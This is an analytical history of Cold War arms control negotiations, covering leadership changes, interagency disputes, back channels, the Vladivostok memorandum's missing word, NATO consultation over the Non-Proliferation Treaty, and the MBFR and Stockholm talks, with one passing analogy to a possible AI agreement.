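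Economic strain had not been enough before. In January 1964, according to the State Department's summary, the CIA reported that Khrushchev wanted to hold down military spending to modernise Soviet farming. The CIA expected this to soften the tone of Soviet policy but not to bring major concessions. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him that October, partly because he had put consumer goods ahead of military programmes, in the view of American analysts. The Soviet economy was in worse trouble by 1985, so the comparison is imperfect, but 1964 suggests that a Soviet leader who tried to save money on weapons risked being removed.

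Circumstances probably explain why Moscow returned to the talks. They might have pushed any new leader towards some limit on missiles in Europe, though probably not towards giving up those in Asia. The leader and the circumstances also overlap as explanations, since the Politburo chose a younger reformer while the economy was failing. A willing leader was not enough to produce a treaty quickly, and START I was not signed until more than six years after Gorbachev came to power.

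### Reviews and open-ended waits

A new administration's review has a fairly predictable length. The gap between inauguration and talks was about four months under Carter, five under Bush, six under Nixon (counting to the date his government offered for talks) and ten under Reagan, an average of a little over six. Election dates are known years ahead, so governments can plan around them. In 1968 Johnson's officials tried to start talks before the handover. Ford avoided a gap in 1974 by keeping the negotiating position and the secretary of state he inherited. Putting something off until after an election can delay it for longer than the campaign lasts. Johnson's administration held back a consular treaty with Moscow in 1964 to avoid a fight before the vote, and the Senate did not approve it until March 1967.

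Waiting for a leader who will accept different terms has no such limit. Gorbachev took office 39 months after the INF talks opened, and nobody in 1981 could have forecast that date or known that a new leader would be more willing. Khrushchev's successors were less interested than he was in working with Washington, and relations were nearly frozen for much of 1965 to 1967, though mainly because of the Vietnam War.

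An agreement also requires willing leaders on both sides at the same time. Carter offered deep cuts to Brezhnev, who rejected them. Gorbachev and Reagan overlapped for 46 months and completed the INF Treaty but not START, which then had to wait for Bush's review.

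## How much time did governments spend negotiating with themselves?

Before an American delegation could offer anything in Geneva, half a dozen agencies in Washington had to accept the offer, or the president had to overrule those that did not. The State Department managed relations with Moscow and the allies. The Office of the Secretary of Defense assessed how a limit would affect American weapons programmes, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave separate advice for the armed services. The arms control agency, which Congress created in 1961, drafted proposals and often supplied the chief negotiator. The CIA estimated what the United States could detect. The staff of the National Security Council (NSC), who worked for the president, had to turn their views into a position or a short list of options.

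### How Washington reached a position

*Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council* (Daalder and Destler, 2001) contains the transcript of a March 2000 discussion among fourteen officials who had worked in this system, some since the 1950s. One of them, Morton Halperin, described how it dealt with biological weapons under two presidents. Early in 1968 Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote to the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, to propose a ban. McNamara asked the Joint Chiefs, who asked the army, which asked the people who ran its biological weapons programme. They replied that they could accept no limits. Nobody above them wanted to fight the army over its own programme, McNamara had the Vietnam War to run, and Rusk would not ask President Johnson to overrule the Pentagon, so the proposal was shelved.

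In 1969 the NSC staff asked the same agencies for a range of options, with the arguments for and against each. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs now had to defend the programme in front of President Nixon. He met Nixon almost every week and could not insist each time that the army's position was vital. He said the military could accept a ban, and Nixon gave up the weapons, a decision the agencies had held up for more than a year.

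An agency could also stop a proposal by refusing a task the proposal depended on. Until 1968 the CIA would not monitor treaties, because publicly accusing Moscow of a violation might expose how the agency had detected it. Its director, Richard Helms, dropped the objection at a meeting on the first SALT proposal. If he had not, Washington could not have relied on satellites to check compliance and would have had to ask for inspectors, whom Moscow was refusing to admit.

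Under Reagan, the State Department and the Pentagon disagreed about whether to seek agreements at all, and the president disliked settling quarrels among his advisers. He wanted both missile defence and deep cuts. In a February 1985 note quoted in *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of Paul Nitze, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam complained that reconciling the two had fallen to an interagency process "simply unable to confront basic questions of this nature". The agencies also got stuck on small matters. Allen Holmes, who chaired many of the working groups, recalled that the staff of Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, once rejected a piece of wording that Perle himself accepted after Holmes found him in the men's room at a British embassy party and had him read it.

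Officials also sometimes kept arguing after a decision. In *Engineer Memoirs*, Rowny recalls that as a presidential adviser from 1985, he sent his disagreements with the State Department to Reagan and won about half of them.

### How Moscow reached a position

Soviet positions came out of a similar argument among fewer participants, known as the Big Five: the defence ministry, the foreign ministry, the KGB, the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised the arms factories. General Nikolai Detinov, who sat opposite Maynard Glitman in the INF talks, later co-wrote a book about them. In ADST's *Ambassador Maynard Wayne Glitman* (2016), Glitman quotes the book's description of the Soviet delegation's instructions as "mainly to prevent American INF deployments".

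The arms industry had its own seat in this group and used it. Linton Brooks told the PIR Center that his Soviet counterpart in the START talks had to satisfy hardliners in the Military-Industrial Commission, while he had to satisfy hardliners in the office of the defense secretary.

The Soviet military also controlled information about the weapons. Brooks's first counterpart had worked on arms control for 25 years without ever seeing a ballistic missile or a bomber. Brooks took his own delegation on a five-day tour of silos, bomber bases, a submarine and a missile factory so that its members would understand what they were asking inspectors to check. A Soviet officer once asked one of Brooks's counterparts to drop a subject while diplomats were in the room, because the foreign ministry wasn't cleared to hear about it. A diplomat without such information could hardly judge whether an American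 proposal would cause trouble at a Soviet base, and presumably had to wait for an answer from someone who could.

Talks could move quickly when a senior officer took part. At Reykjavik in 1986 Marshal Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, ignored the diplomat Viktor Karpov's attempts to intervene, and by morning the two teams had agreed on START's main cuts. Even he could not offer cuts in the missiles in Asia, which he told the Americans was a decision above his "pay grade". Holmes said that Secretary of State Shultz came to treat Akhromeyev's presence as a sign that a meeting could make progress.

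A senior Soviet officer could probably settle details on the spot once the leadership wanted an agreement. Rowny went further and concluded that Moscow sent a top military man whenever it was ready for a deal, but one of his own examples contradicts this. Marshal Ogarkov appeared in March 1977, during the visit when Brezhnev rejected both of Carter's proposals.

### The walk in the woods

In 1982 Nitze tried to get round both bureaucracies. On 16 or 17 July (accounts differ) he and the chief Soviet INF negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, went for a walk in the hills near Geneva and went through four papers that Nitze had written without clearing them with Washington. The last one listed fifteen elements of a compromise. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe, the Soviet ones for SS-20s and the American ones for slower cruise missiles. The United States would give up the Pershing II, and the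 Soviet Union could keep 90 SS-20s in Asia.

Reagan had authorised Nitze to explore any chance of significant movement, but also told him that even one nuclear missile in Europe was too many. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, from the same biography, reports that Nitze took the papers to the national security adviser on 27 July. Two days later Richard Boverie of the NSC staff wrote that the formula could lead to early movement if the president discarded his existing guidance. But he added that Nitze had gone "far beyond his instructions" and might have undercut the zero option.

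Other officials objected that the bargain was unequal, whatever the numbers, because one side would have ballistic missiles and the other cruise missiles. According to ADST's interview with Glitman, opposition grew through the summer while no word came from Kvitsinsky. On 29 September, about ten and a half weeks after the walk, Nitze told him that Washington considered the package unequal but wanted to keep talking privately. Kvitsinsky handed over a paper restating the old Soviet position and closed the channel.

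When the story leaked, the press treated it largely as a Washington quarrel, and the public got the impression that Washington had killed a deal. Glitman, who was Nitze's deputy, blames Moscow. The order of events supports him, since Kvitsinsky came to the meeting with his refusal already written. The formula also accepted American missiles in Europe, which the Soviet delegation had orders to prevent. If Moscow had said yes, opposition in Washington might well have stopped the deal anyway.

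In March 1983, eight months after Nitze's walk in the woods, Reagan offered to settle for equal numbers above zero. The offer adopted part of Nitze's approach but kept the Pershing II. Moscow rejected this offer too, so the eight months probably did not delay an agreement.

### Kissinger's private channel

In SALT I the White House bypassed its own delegation. Gerard Smith, the head of the arms control agency, led a team with members from the State Department, the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs. Nitze represented the Pentagon, and his aims differed from those of the people in charge of policy, according to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, another chapter of the biography. The members from the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs had their own secure lines home, so they could report on the talks to superiors who were arguing in Washington about what the delegation should say.

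The disagreements soon reached the newspapers. *Nixon and Arms Control* explains that Nixon and Kissinger turned to private talks with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to break the deadlock with Moscow and avoid the usual interagency process. Kissinger and Dobrynin settled the framework of SALT I between January and May 1971. Smith heard about it two days before Nixon's announcement. Raymond Garthoff, a senior member of the delegation, already knew something was going on because the Russians had told him.

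Kissinger and Dobrynin had done in four months what the delegations had failed to do in fourteen. One reason was that Kissinger largely wrote his own instructions. He writes in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that he took part in every stage of policy, while Dobrynin carried out decisions in which he had little say. Another reason was that the agencies had already done the analysis. Kissinger chaired the Verification Panel, a committee of senior officials, and its working group studied the issues in detail. Philip Odeen, who chaired that group, said the official and private talks drew on the same body of work, although most of the people who produced it did not know about the private talks.

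It is hard to say how much time the channel saved overall, because the delegations needed another year to turn the framework into texts. It also caused mistakes. At the Moscow summit of May 1972, Nixon and Kissinger negotiated the final terms while the delegation waited in Helsinki. They tentatively accepted a rule on changes to missile silos that would have prevented the United States from putting multiple warheads on its missiles. The delegation caught the error only because Kissinger kept a second private line open to Smith. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) calls the whole negotiation a "train wreck" and criticises the two men for bargaining against a deadline without their own team and translators.

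Kissinger still had to consult the Joint Chiefs when he negotiated in secret. Former aides remembered summoning them, unshaven, to the White House at about six in the morning because he needed a decision. Odeen recalled having two to four hours to get answers to important questions from Moscow. Once nobody could find Helms, who was apparently out shopping.

The Carter administration ran a private channel with fewer of these drawbacks. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Dobrynin exchanged unofficial papers, of which the State Department kept two copies. Vance discussed them with the defense secretary and the national security adviser, who met him regularly for lunch. Once the three agreed, the chief negotiator, Paul Warnke, put the result into treaty language and sent it back through the agencies for approval. Thomas McNamara, who drafted the American papers, believes that SALT II would not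 have been finished in Carter's term without the channel. He may overrate his own channel, but it had an advantage over Kissinger's because the heads of the departments that had to defend the treaty already knew what was in it.

### One missing word

Ford and Brezhnev agreed to equal ceilings at Vladivostok in November 1974, after a long quarrel in Washington. Kissinger had asked whether the delegation could offer Moscow a lead in total launchers in exchange for an American lead in launchers with multiple warheads. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, dismissed the idea, according to a Department of Defense history. In *The Detente Dilemma*, a memoir extract in Time, Kissinger admits that he cannot prove what SALT would have achieved in 1974 with "a functioning President and a united American Government".

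The Soviet side's one-page memorandum of the agreement counted "air-to-surface missiles" with ranges over 600 kilometres towards each side's limit of 2,400 launchers and bombers. The Americans had expected the limit to cover only *ballistic* missiles launched from aircraft, which neither side possessed. Without the word "ballistic", it also covered the cruise missiles that the US Air Force was planning to put on its bombers, at 12 to 20 per aircraft. At 20 each, 120 bombers would have used up the entire American limit, leaving no room for missiles in silos or submarines.

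*START With the Lesson of Vladivostok*, a Los Angeles Times article by a nuclear weapons specialist on Ford's NSC staff, describes how Kissinger and his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, reviewed a draft, asked for a few changes and missed the word. The specialist had prepared the issues for the summit but saw the text only a couple of days later, after Kissinger and Dobrynin had signed it. Moscow would not reopen it, so Kissinger stopped trying and left the matter to the delegations in Geneva as a "technical detail". The Americans there offered other limits on air-launched cruise missiles, which brought in other kinds of cruise missiles and the question of verification, and the talks deadlocked.

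The article suggests that Ford may have lost the 1976 election because of the mistake, which is a lot to attribute to one missing adjective. Moscow wanted to restrict cruise missiles whatever the memorandum said, and the Backfire bomber was also in dispute. But the missing word gave Soviet negotiators a signed American concession to insist on. The argument over cruise missiles was still unresolved fourteen months later, when Kissinger held talks in Moscow in January 1976. That is the longest delay in SALT II that can plausibly be attributed to how Washington conducted its own business, and Moscow was responsible for part of it. Two or three agencies could have reviewed the text in perhaps a day.

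### Was it waste?

An agency that lost an argument inside the government could continue it in the Senate. John McCone, the CIA director, opposed the 1963 test ban. Carl Kaysen, then Kennedy's deputy national security adviser, told Daalder and Destler's roundtable that McCone sent someone to help a Senate subcommittee collect testimony against it. The White House meanwhile bargained with the Joint Chiefs over "safeguards", military measures to make up for the loss of atmospheric tests. David Aaron, who held Kaysen's post under Carter, said that it became routine to give the Chiefs something at the end of a negotiation.

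Weapons programmes approved to win support for one treaty could delay the next. After SALT I, the NSC staff had its own list of programmes, which included cruise missiles, although the services had shown little interest in them. The air force feared the missiles would threaten its manned aircraft, so part of the programme went to the navy, and the two services began to compete. The SALT II negotiations then stalled over cruise missiles.

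Consulting the Chiefs could be quick. Before each trip to Moscow, Shultz had breakfast with them and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, and promised the Chiefs he would accept nothing unexpected until he had checked with them. Jonathan Howe, who worked for both the State Department and the Joint Chiefs in the 1980s, said the department and the Chiefs often agreed, and disagreed with Weinberger's office. Shultz thus spent a few hours to gain the support of the officers whose testimony senators would want to hear.

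Skipping internal consultation also caused problems. A very small group prepared the American side for Reykjavik, where Reagan proposed abolishing all offensive ballistic missiles within ten years. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs made his unhappiness known afterwards. Carter's senior advisers devised the deep cuts proposal of March 1977 largely among themselves. Aaron said the staff were apprehensive because many had worked for Ford and knew what Moscow thought it had already agreed. In that case, a slower internal process might have saved months overall.

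The delays that look wasteful came from disputes that nobody would settle. In the 1990s American agencies argued for nine to twelve months over whether the Chemical Weapons Convention barred the military from certain uses of riot control agents such as tear gas. Elisa Harris, who handled the issue on the NSC staff, wrote memos that "never got any boxes checked", because senior officials did not want to give President Clinton a hard choice involving the Pentagon. The national security adviser and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs eventually settled the dispute. Halperin thought the administration's policy reviews had encouraged this avoidance, because asking agencies to report their differences reminded the agencies to hide them.

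John Holum, who ran the arms control agency under Clinton, replied that a president cannot decide the colour of a filter used in an inspection, and that thousands of such questions were open at once. Somebody below the president needs the authority to settle them, as Brooks found with his last 104 issues in START. The first Bush administration gave much of that work to an unofficial committee that its members called the "ungroup". Roughly the same officials, from all the main agencies, served on it for all four years. Susan Koch, who worked with the group, credits it with START II, though she adds that the earlier work on START I and the euphoria of Russia's first months of independence also helped.

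## How did alliances slow the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Once the agencies in Washington had agreed on a position, America's allies still had to accept it. Consulting NATO took two months of 1987 on INF but years on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although Washington and Moscow had shared the treaty's aim from early on. In December 1961 both voted for an Irish resolution that the UN General Assembly passed unanimously. It called for an agreement under which states with nuclear weapons would not hand over control of them and other states would not make or acquire them. The treaty opened for signature 79 months later, on 1 July 1968.

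The fullest record of those months is a once-secret history that the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency compiled for the White House. The agency wanted the treaty more than any other department did, and it lost several of the arguments the history describes. The history may therefore be a little unkind to the agency's opponents, but it cites a cable or memorandum for nearly every step.

### The Multilateral Force

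West Germany had no nuclear weapons of its own, but it had American ones on its soil and wanted a say in their use. In response, the United States proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet of missile-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. Cameron explains that a council of the participating states would control the fleet, and the United States would keep a veto over firing. American officials held that the fleet would not spread nuclear weapons, because no country would gain any of its own. Soviet leaders saw it as a way for West Germans to gain access to nuclear weapons.

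In March 1962 Secretary of State Rusk offered Gromyko a joint declaration similar to the Irish resolution. Gromyko objected that it would let NATO arm German forces. In December 1964 he told Rusk that Moscow would regard NATO's proposed nuclear fleet in any form as a "hostile act". Locks on the weapons and assurances did not reassure him, because a government could change its policy.

Bonn would not renounce nuclear weapons until the fleet existed. Moscow would not sign a treaty if the fleet went ahead, so Washington could not get both signatures. In April 1964 President Johnson gave the fleet priority over a treaty and aimed to finish negotiating it by the end of the year. In June the arms control agency asked for an intensified effort on a treaty as soon as the fleet was settled, and in August it asked for that effort to begin immediately. Other departments resisted both times. The Joint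 Chiefs of Staff said that the fleet negotiations were entering a critical stage.

China tested its first bomb that October, and the fleet's charter was still unsigned the following April. William Foster, the agency's director, then warned that Washington might end up with neither a fleet nor a treaty. A committee of cabinet officers agreed to look for wording that would neither forbid nor permit a joint force.

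The allies spent much of the next four months arguing about whether a future united Western Europe could have its own nuclear weapons. West Germany and Italy wanted to leave room for this, while Britain wanted the existing nuclear powers to keep a permanent veto over any joint force. The American draft forbade any step that raised the total number of states and organisations able to use nuclear weapons independently. A European force could therefore decide by majority vote, but only if an existing nuclear power such as Britain merged its own weapons into it. The Americans presented the draft on 17 August 1965 to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, the negotiating forum in Geneva. The British delegate, Lord Chalfont, said publicly that he would have preferred to rule out such a force.

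The Soviet draft followed on 24 September. It would have barred allies without nuclear weapons from any part in the "ownership, control or use" of such weapons, which threatened NATO's existing arrangements.

### Settling the word "transfer"

By the summer of 1966, Soviet diplomats were saying privately that Moscow did not mean to upset existing arrangements and only wanted to deny West Germany "physical access" to the weapons. Rusk drafted a treaty that banned physical access, but it went no further after Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, pointed out that allied troops already transported American warheads and attached them to their own aircraft and missiles. The warheads had locks and stayed formally in American custody, but the troops plainly had physical access. Ten days earlier, Foster had told the Geneva conference that the allies did none of this, which his agency acknowledged in its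 history was inaccurate.

Gromyko and Rusk discussed the problem in September, during the General Assembly, and agreed that the treaty should deal only with what it prohibited. Gromyko wanted it to ban transfers to groups of states as well as to single states, but Foster thought that naming alliances would aggravate German resentment. On 24 September the Americans suggested banning transfer "to any recipient whatsoever", which would cover an alliance without mentioning it. Gromyko complained on 10 October that this did not rule out transfer into "collective" hands. Five weeks later the Soviet delegation put the phrase in its own draft, and on 5 December it chose the version that became Article I. That version barred nuclear-weapon states from transferring the weapons, or control over them, to any recipient, directly or indirectly.

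The Americans read this as banning a fleet whose members jointly owned warheads. In their reading, it did not cover missiles and aircraft without warheads, consultation among allies, or American warheads stored in Europe. They also held that the treaty would no longer apply if the allies decided to go to war, and that a united Europe could still inherit British or French weapons. Oleg Grinevsky, a Soviet delegate, said the Americans could hold this last view, but Moscow would have to reject it if they stated it publicly.

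Cameron attributes the compromise to fresh evidence, after more Chinese tests, that India was moving towards a bomb. Moscow let the plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet lapse without insisting that Washington renounce it. NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group with a permanent seat for West Germany. American support for the fleet had also been weakening. In June the Joint Chiefs saw no military need for new sharing arrangements, and in late September Chancellor Ludwig Erhard told Johnson that West Germany was not pressing for joint ownership of nuclear weapons for the time being.

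The speed of the settlement is evidence against the view, held by some American officials in 1964, that Moscow's real objection was to NATO and that giving up the fleet would therefore achieve little. The two sides agreed on Article I less than eleven weeks after Gromyko's first September meeting with Rusk. Washington spent six of those weeks preparing a new draft after rejecting its own negotiators' version.

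### Who would inspect West European plants?

The treaty also needed a way to check that civil nuclear plants were not supplying weapons programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ran inspections for this, known as safeguards, but had only 12 inspectors in early 1967. Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy body, already inspected plants in the Community's six member states, including West Germany, Italy and France.

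Moscow would not accept Euratom's inspections, which in its view meant members of one military bloc checking each other. Egypt's delegate said the non-aligned states could never accept the IAEA for themselves and Euratom for Western Europe. But France would not sign the treaty or admit IAEA inspectors, so its Euratom partners expected IAEA inspections to put them at a disadvantage against French industry. German officials also worried that East European inspectors would steal industrial secrets. IAEA inspections raised a legal difficulty too, because Euratom owned all the fissionable material for peaceful use in its member countries, and at four sites even the host government's officials needed Euratom's consent to inspect.

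The United States insisted on inspections. The Soviet draft of 1965 contained none, and in November 1966 the Soviet delegation was still willing to leave them out. Foster thought the inspection clause was as important as any other in the treaty, and Senator John Pastore doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty without one. Washington could have avoided the Euratom dispute by giving up verification, but then nobody could have checked whether countries were complying.

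Foster had hoped to present a joint draft in February 1967, but the allies needed more time, so the Geneva conference adjourned from 23 March until May. Kurt Georg Kiesinger, Erhard's successor, had publicly complained of "nuclear complicity" between Washington and Moscow. Writing to Rusk in *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Fisher sorted the allies' concerns into three groups: inspections, the right to form a European federation, and a mixture of NATO security and competition in civil nuclear power.

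West Germany asked for special status for countries with nuclear reactors, and for a treaty lasting only five or ten years. Fisher doubted that special status would mean much, since 50 countries had reactors. To answer the charge of discrimination, his agency proposed opening American civil plants to IAEA inspection as well, although nobody suspected the United States of hiding a bomb programme in them.

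On 24 August 1967 the two superpowers presented matching drafts in Geneva that left Article III, on inspections, blank. A week later the Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, offered a text for the article, according to the later part of the agency's history, released by the U.S. Department of State. States could make their inspection agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", which let Euratom negotiate for its members without being named in the treaty. Talks would start within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreements would take effect within 18 months after that.

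The West German ambassador to NATO called this proposal the first sign that Moscow understood inspections, but he rejected it because it covered whole facilities as well as nuclear material, and because the phrase "together with other States" did not describe a supranational body. Italy wanted a deadline of five years instead of two and feared a "guillotine", meaning that IAEA inspection would begin automatically if the two bodies missed the deadline. On 24 October Euratom's side set out five principles of its own. The superpowers presented a complete draft, including Article III, on 18 January 1968.

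Those four and a half months produced two small changes to Roshchin's text, both of which helped Bonn. The final article dropped the sentence that extended inspection procedures to facilities, and it based inspections on an agreement that each state negotiates with the IAEA. It kept the two-year timetable and the phrase about other states.

The separate agreement took much longer. Euratom, the IAEA and Euratom's members without nuclear weapons signed it in April 1973. Euratom kept its own inspectors, and the IAEA gained the right to verify their findings. West Germany, which had signed the treaty in November 1969, ratified it on 2 May 1975. That was 82 months after the treaty opened for signature, longer than the negotiation had lasted.

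### What the non-aligned states obtained

Eight states in the Geneva committee belonged to neither bloc: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. In September 1965 they said that a treaty should come with, or lead to, real steps towards nuclear disarmament. India also wanted protection against nuclear blackmail by China, and Sweden wanted the same inspections for every country.

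The non-nuclear states obtained less than they asked for. Article IV protects their right to peaceful nuclear technology, a provision Mexico had proposed in March 1967, and Article V promises them the benefits of any peaceful nuclear explosions. Regular conferences review how the treaty is working. The parties must pursue negotiations on disarmament under Article VI, but Cameron notes that the treaty does not oblige them to conclude any.

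Alliances also limited the security promises made to non-nuclear states. In February 1966 Premier Kosygin offered a ban on using nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that had none on their territory. Most of the eight non-aligned states liked the idea. The Joint Chiefs opposed it partly because it would not protect allies that hosted American weapons. The non-aligned states got a Security Council resolution in June 1968 instead of a treaty article, and India never signed the treaty.

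### Months with allies, months with Moscow

The table divides the 79 months by whom Washington had to persuade next.

| Period | Months | Whom Washington had to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| December 1961 to April 1964 | 28 | Moscow, about nuclear sharing in NATO |
| April 1964 to April 1965 | 12½ | Allies, about the Multilateral Force |
| April to August 1965 | 4 | Allies, about the American draft |
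| August 1965 to December 1966 | 15½ | Moscow, about "transfer" |
| December 1966 to January 1968 | 13½ | Allies, about Euratom and the meaning of Article I |
| January to July 1968 | 5½ | Non-aligned states and the General Assembly |

The United States spent about 30 months bargaining with its allies and about 44 bargaining with the Soviet Union. This split is rough, because Washington was also negotiating Article III with Moscow in 1967, and cabinet officers were still arguing among themselves in 1964. It also understates the role of alliances, since the dispute with Moscow was mostly about what NATO might allow West Germany to do. Counted by subject, about 74 of the 79 months concerned the allies. Even without the proposed NATO nuclear fleet, a treaty might not have followed in 1962, because Soviet negotiators also demanded changes to NATO's existing arrangements and dropped that demand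 only in 1966.

### Did consultation buy participation?

One defense of the long consultation is that a treaty without West Germany would hardly have been worth signing. Moscow wanted above all to keep Bonn from getting the bomb, and Washington feared that the Germans would not stay content with NATO's arrangements if countries such as India or Sweden went nuclear. The states whose consent took longest were also the ones whose absence would have weakened the treaty most, and an AI agreement might similarly depend on the countries that make advanced chips. Popp, Horovitz and Wenger (2017), in *Negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, call the regime discriminatory but also count 190 signatories. States that accept a lesser status probably need to feel that they were heard.

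The argument is strongest for the 13½ months spent largely on Euratom. West Germany and Italy did not ratify until they had an acceptable inspection agreement, which Article III allowed for. If the superpowers had imposed the IAEA's inspectors in early 1967, they would have had a treaty sooner, but quite possibly without the European states it was meant to bind.

The case for delay is much weaker for the year that Washington spent waiting for the Multilateral Force, which was never created. The wait may have shown Bonn that the Americans had tried. But when Willy Brandt became West German foreign minister in December 1966, he told Secretary of State Dean Rusk to forget the clause on a future European force, which the allies had quarrelled over in the summer of 1965. Brandt was not sure that his cabinet would agree, but the change of government had brought in a minister ready to give up what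 his predecessor, Gerhard Schröder, had insisted on for years.

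## Why did conventional forces in Europe take fifteen years after Helsinki?

When 35 governments signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975, eleven of them had already spent 21 months in Vienna discussing cuts to their armies in central Europe. NATO had wanted talks on troop cuts, Moscow had wanted a European security conference that would recognise the borders drawn after 1945, and each had agreed to the other's project in return for its own. Moscow got what it wanted at Helsinki, but NATO waited another fifteen years for an agreement on conventional forces.

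### Counting soldiers in Vienna

NATO wanted talks partly because of American politics. Senator Mike Mansfield had been pressing since 1966 to bring US troops home from Europe, and a negotiation might at least get Soviet withdrawals in exchange. Soviet leaders cared most about the West German army, which supplied about 45 per cent of NATO's forces, according to *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson, 2013). In 1973, a dispute over whether cuts should apply to Hungary, where Soviet troops were based, stopped the preliminary talks for more than three months.

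Both sides presented proposals that November. The Warsaw Pact wanted each alliance to remove 20,000 men and then 15 per cent of the rest. NATO wanted both to come down to the same ceiling of 700,000 ground troops. Tanks illustrate why the difference mattered. In central Europe the Pact had 16,000 and NATO had 6,700, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. Scrapping 1,000 tanks on each side would have raised the ratio to 2.6, and scrapping 15 per cent would have left it unchanged. Under an equal ceiling of 6,700, the Pact would have scrapped 9,300 and NATO none.

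The sides also disagreed about whether the limits should apply to countries or alliances. The Pact wanted a ceiling for each country, which would have capped the West German army. NATO wanted one for each alliance, so that its members could make up for one another's cuts. NATO's proposed first step would have sent home 29,000 American soldiers in exchange for 68,000 Soviet soldiers and 1,700 tanks. Kissinger told British officials that "no Soviet negotiator can sell this to the Politburo", though he did not mind it as an opening position. In December 1975 NATO offered to withdraw 1,000 American nuclear warheads as well, but the Pact still refused.

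In June 1978 the Pact accepted the equal ceiling, and the argument moved to how many soldiers it already had. The West estimated 960,000 and the East declared about 800,000. Nelson describes both figures as covering air and ground forces, but they make sense only for ground troops, since the proposed ceiling for the two together was 900,000. To meet the ground ceiling of 700,000, the Pact would have had to cut about 100,000 soldiers by its own count and 260,000 by the West's. If the West was right, the Pact could have made the smaller cut and still been about 160,000 over the ceiling.

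Some of the gap between the two sides' troop counts came from disagreement over which civilian employees counted as soldiers. Soviet secrecy made it worse, because the Warsaw Pact released no figures of its own until June 1976. The Western count was also uncertain. In July 1973 two White House officials warned Kissinger that the American data was "turning to jelly" because the CIA had just found 70,000 and possibly 120,000 more Soviet ground troops in the area, according to *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, a collection of American documents. Bluth, who used Eastern archives, concludes that the Pact was trying to preserve its advantages while constraining West Germany. That is a reason to doubt the Pact's figures, but it does not show that the Western ones were right.

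Neither superpower's leaders cared enough to break the deadlock. Defense Secretary Schlesinger wrote to Kissinger that Washington "could not move on MBFR until the SALT stage had been set". Jonathan Dean, an American ambassador at the talks, thought both superpowers gave them low priority because national survival did not seem to be at stake. He described a vicious circle in which lack of progress reduced political interest, which made progress less likely. Washington saw the talks as mainly a European concern, while West Germany was reluctant to take the lead.

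Nelson offers a different explanation, that the proposals were too narrow to make anyone safer. They left out the western Soviet Union, where reinforcements would have come from. The two explanations fit together, since leaders had little reason to spend effort on cuts that would hardly change the military balance. By 1985 both sides were proposing that 11,500 Soviet soldiers leave, a sixth of NATO's original demand, and differed over whether 5,000 or 6,500 Americans should go. They also still disagreed about inspection, and neither would compromise on it for such small cuts. Freedman, in *Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions*, treats the talks as proof that negotiations can stagnate when they start for political purposes, without a clear basis for agreement.

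### From Helsinki to Stockholm

The Helsinki measures required little of states. They promised 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops, and the Soviet Union had to give notice only of those within 250 kilometres of its European borders. Inviting observers was optional. Lundin (2019), in *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe*, recalls a joke that CBM, short for confidence-building measure, stood for "calorie building meals", because hosts fed their visitors well and told them hardly anything.

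A follow-up conference in Madrid, from November 1980 to September 1983, set stricter terms for the next round of talks. New measures had to be militarily significant and verifiable, and to apply as far east as the Ural Mountains. Delegates met in Stockholm in January 1984, weeks after the Soviet walkout from the missile talks. They spent the first eighteen months arguing about whether to adopt declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, or the concrete measures that NATO wanted.

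Lundin, then a junior Swedish diplomat, says that the chief Soviet delegate, Oleg Grinevsky, had instructions to muddle through and keep the conference going. Grinevsky later described trying to persuade Marshal Ogarkov, then chief of the Soviet general staff, that giving notice of exercises would help Moscow. Ogarkov unfolded a map of recent manoeuvres on which five arrows ran into West Germany. He explained that Soviet forces were rehearsing an offensive that would begin with tens or even hundreds of nuclear strikes, and could not let foreigners watch. This is one man's recollection, but it would explain why better drafting did not help. The Americans also had a secret to protect, and refused to give notice of naval movements.

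In 1986 Gorbachev's government gave the military what Lundin calls harsh instructions to accept inspection. Moscow signalled its willingness to do so only in late summer. The delegates had to finish by 19 September, so they stopped the conference clock that evening and adopted the text three days later. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* gives the terms of both agreements.

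| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of exercises | 21 days, above 25,000 troops | 42 days, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Observers | Host may invite them | Host must invite all signatories, from 17,000 troops |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from the border | To the Urals |
| Very large exercises | No restriction | None above 75,000 troops unless announced two years ahead |
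| Inspection | None | On demand, with no right of refusal |

A government that doubted another's compliance could name an area and ask to inspect it. The host had to answer within 24 hours and admit a team of up to four within 36. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both. The host could close off sensitive installations but could not delay the visit by disputing the reasons for it. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, which could hardly have guarded against a surprise attack from a country the size of the Soviet Union. Lundin sees their value in the principle that Moscow had conceded.

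### The mandate and the treaty

In April 1986 Gorbachev suggested widening the force reduction talks. He also conceded that the side with more weapons should cut more, which Soviet negotiators in Vienna had resisted for years. According to FAS, NATO set up a task force that May and needed until December to agree on a reply. Sixteen NATO countries and seven Warsaw Pact countries began negotiating a mandate on 17 February 1987 and finished on 14 January 1989. France, which had boycotted the earlier talks because it objected to a negotiation between blocs, took part this time.

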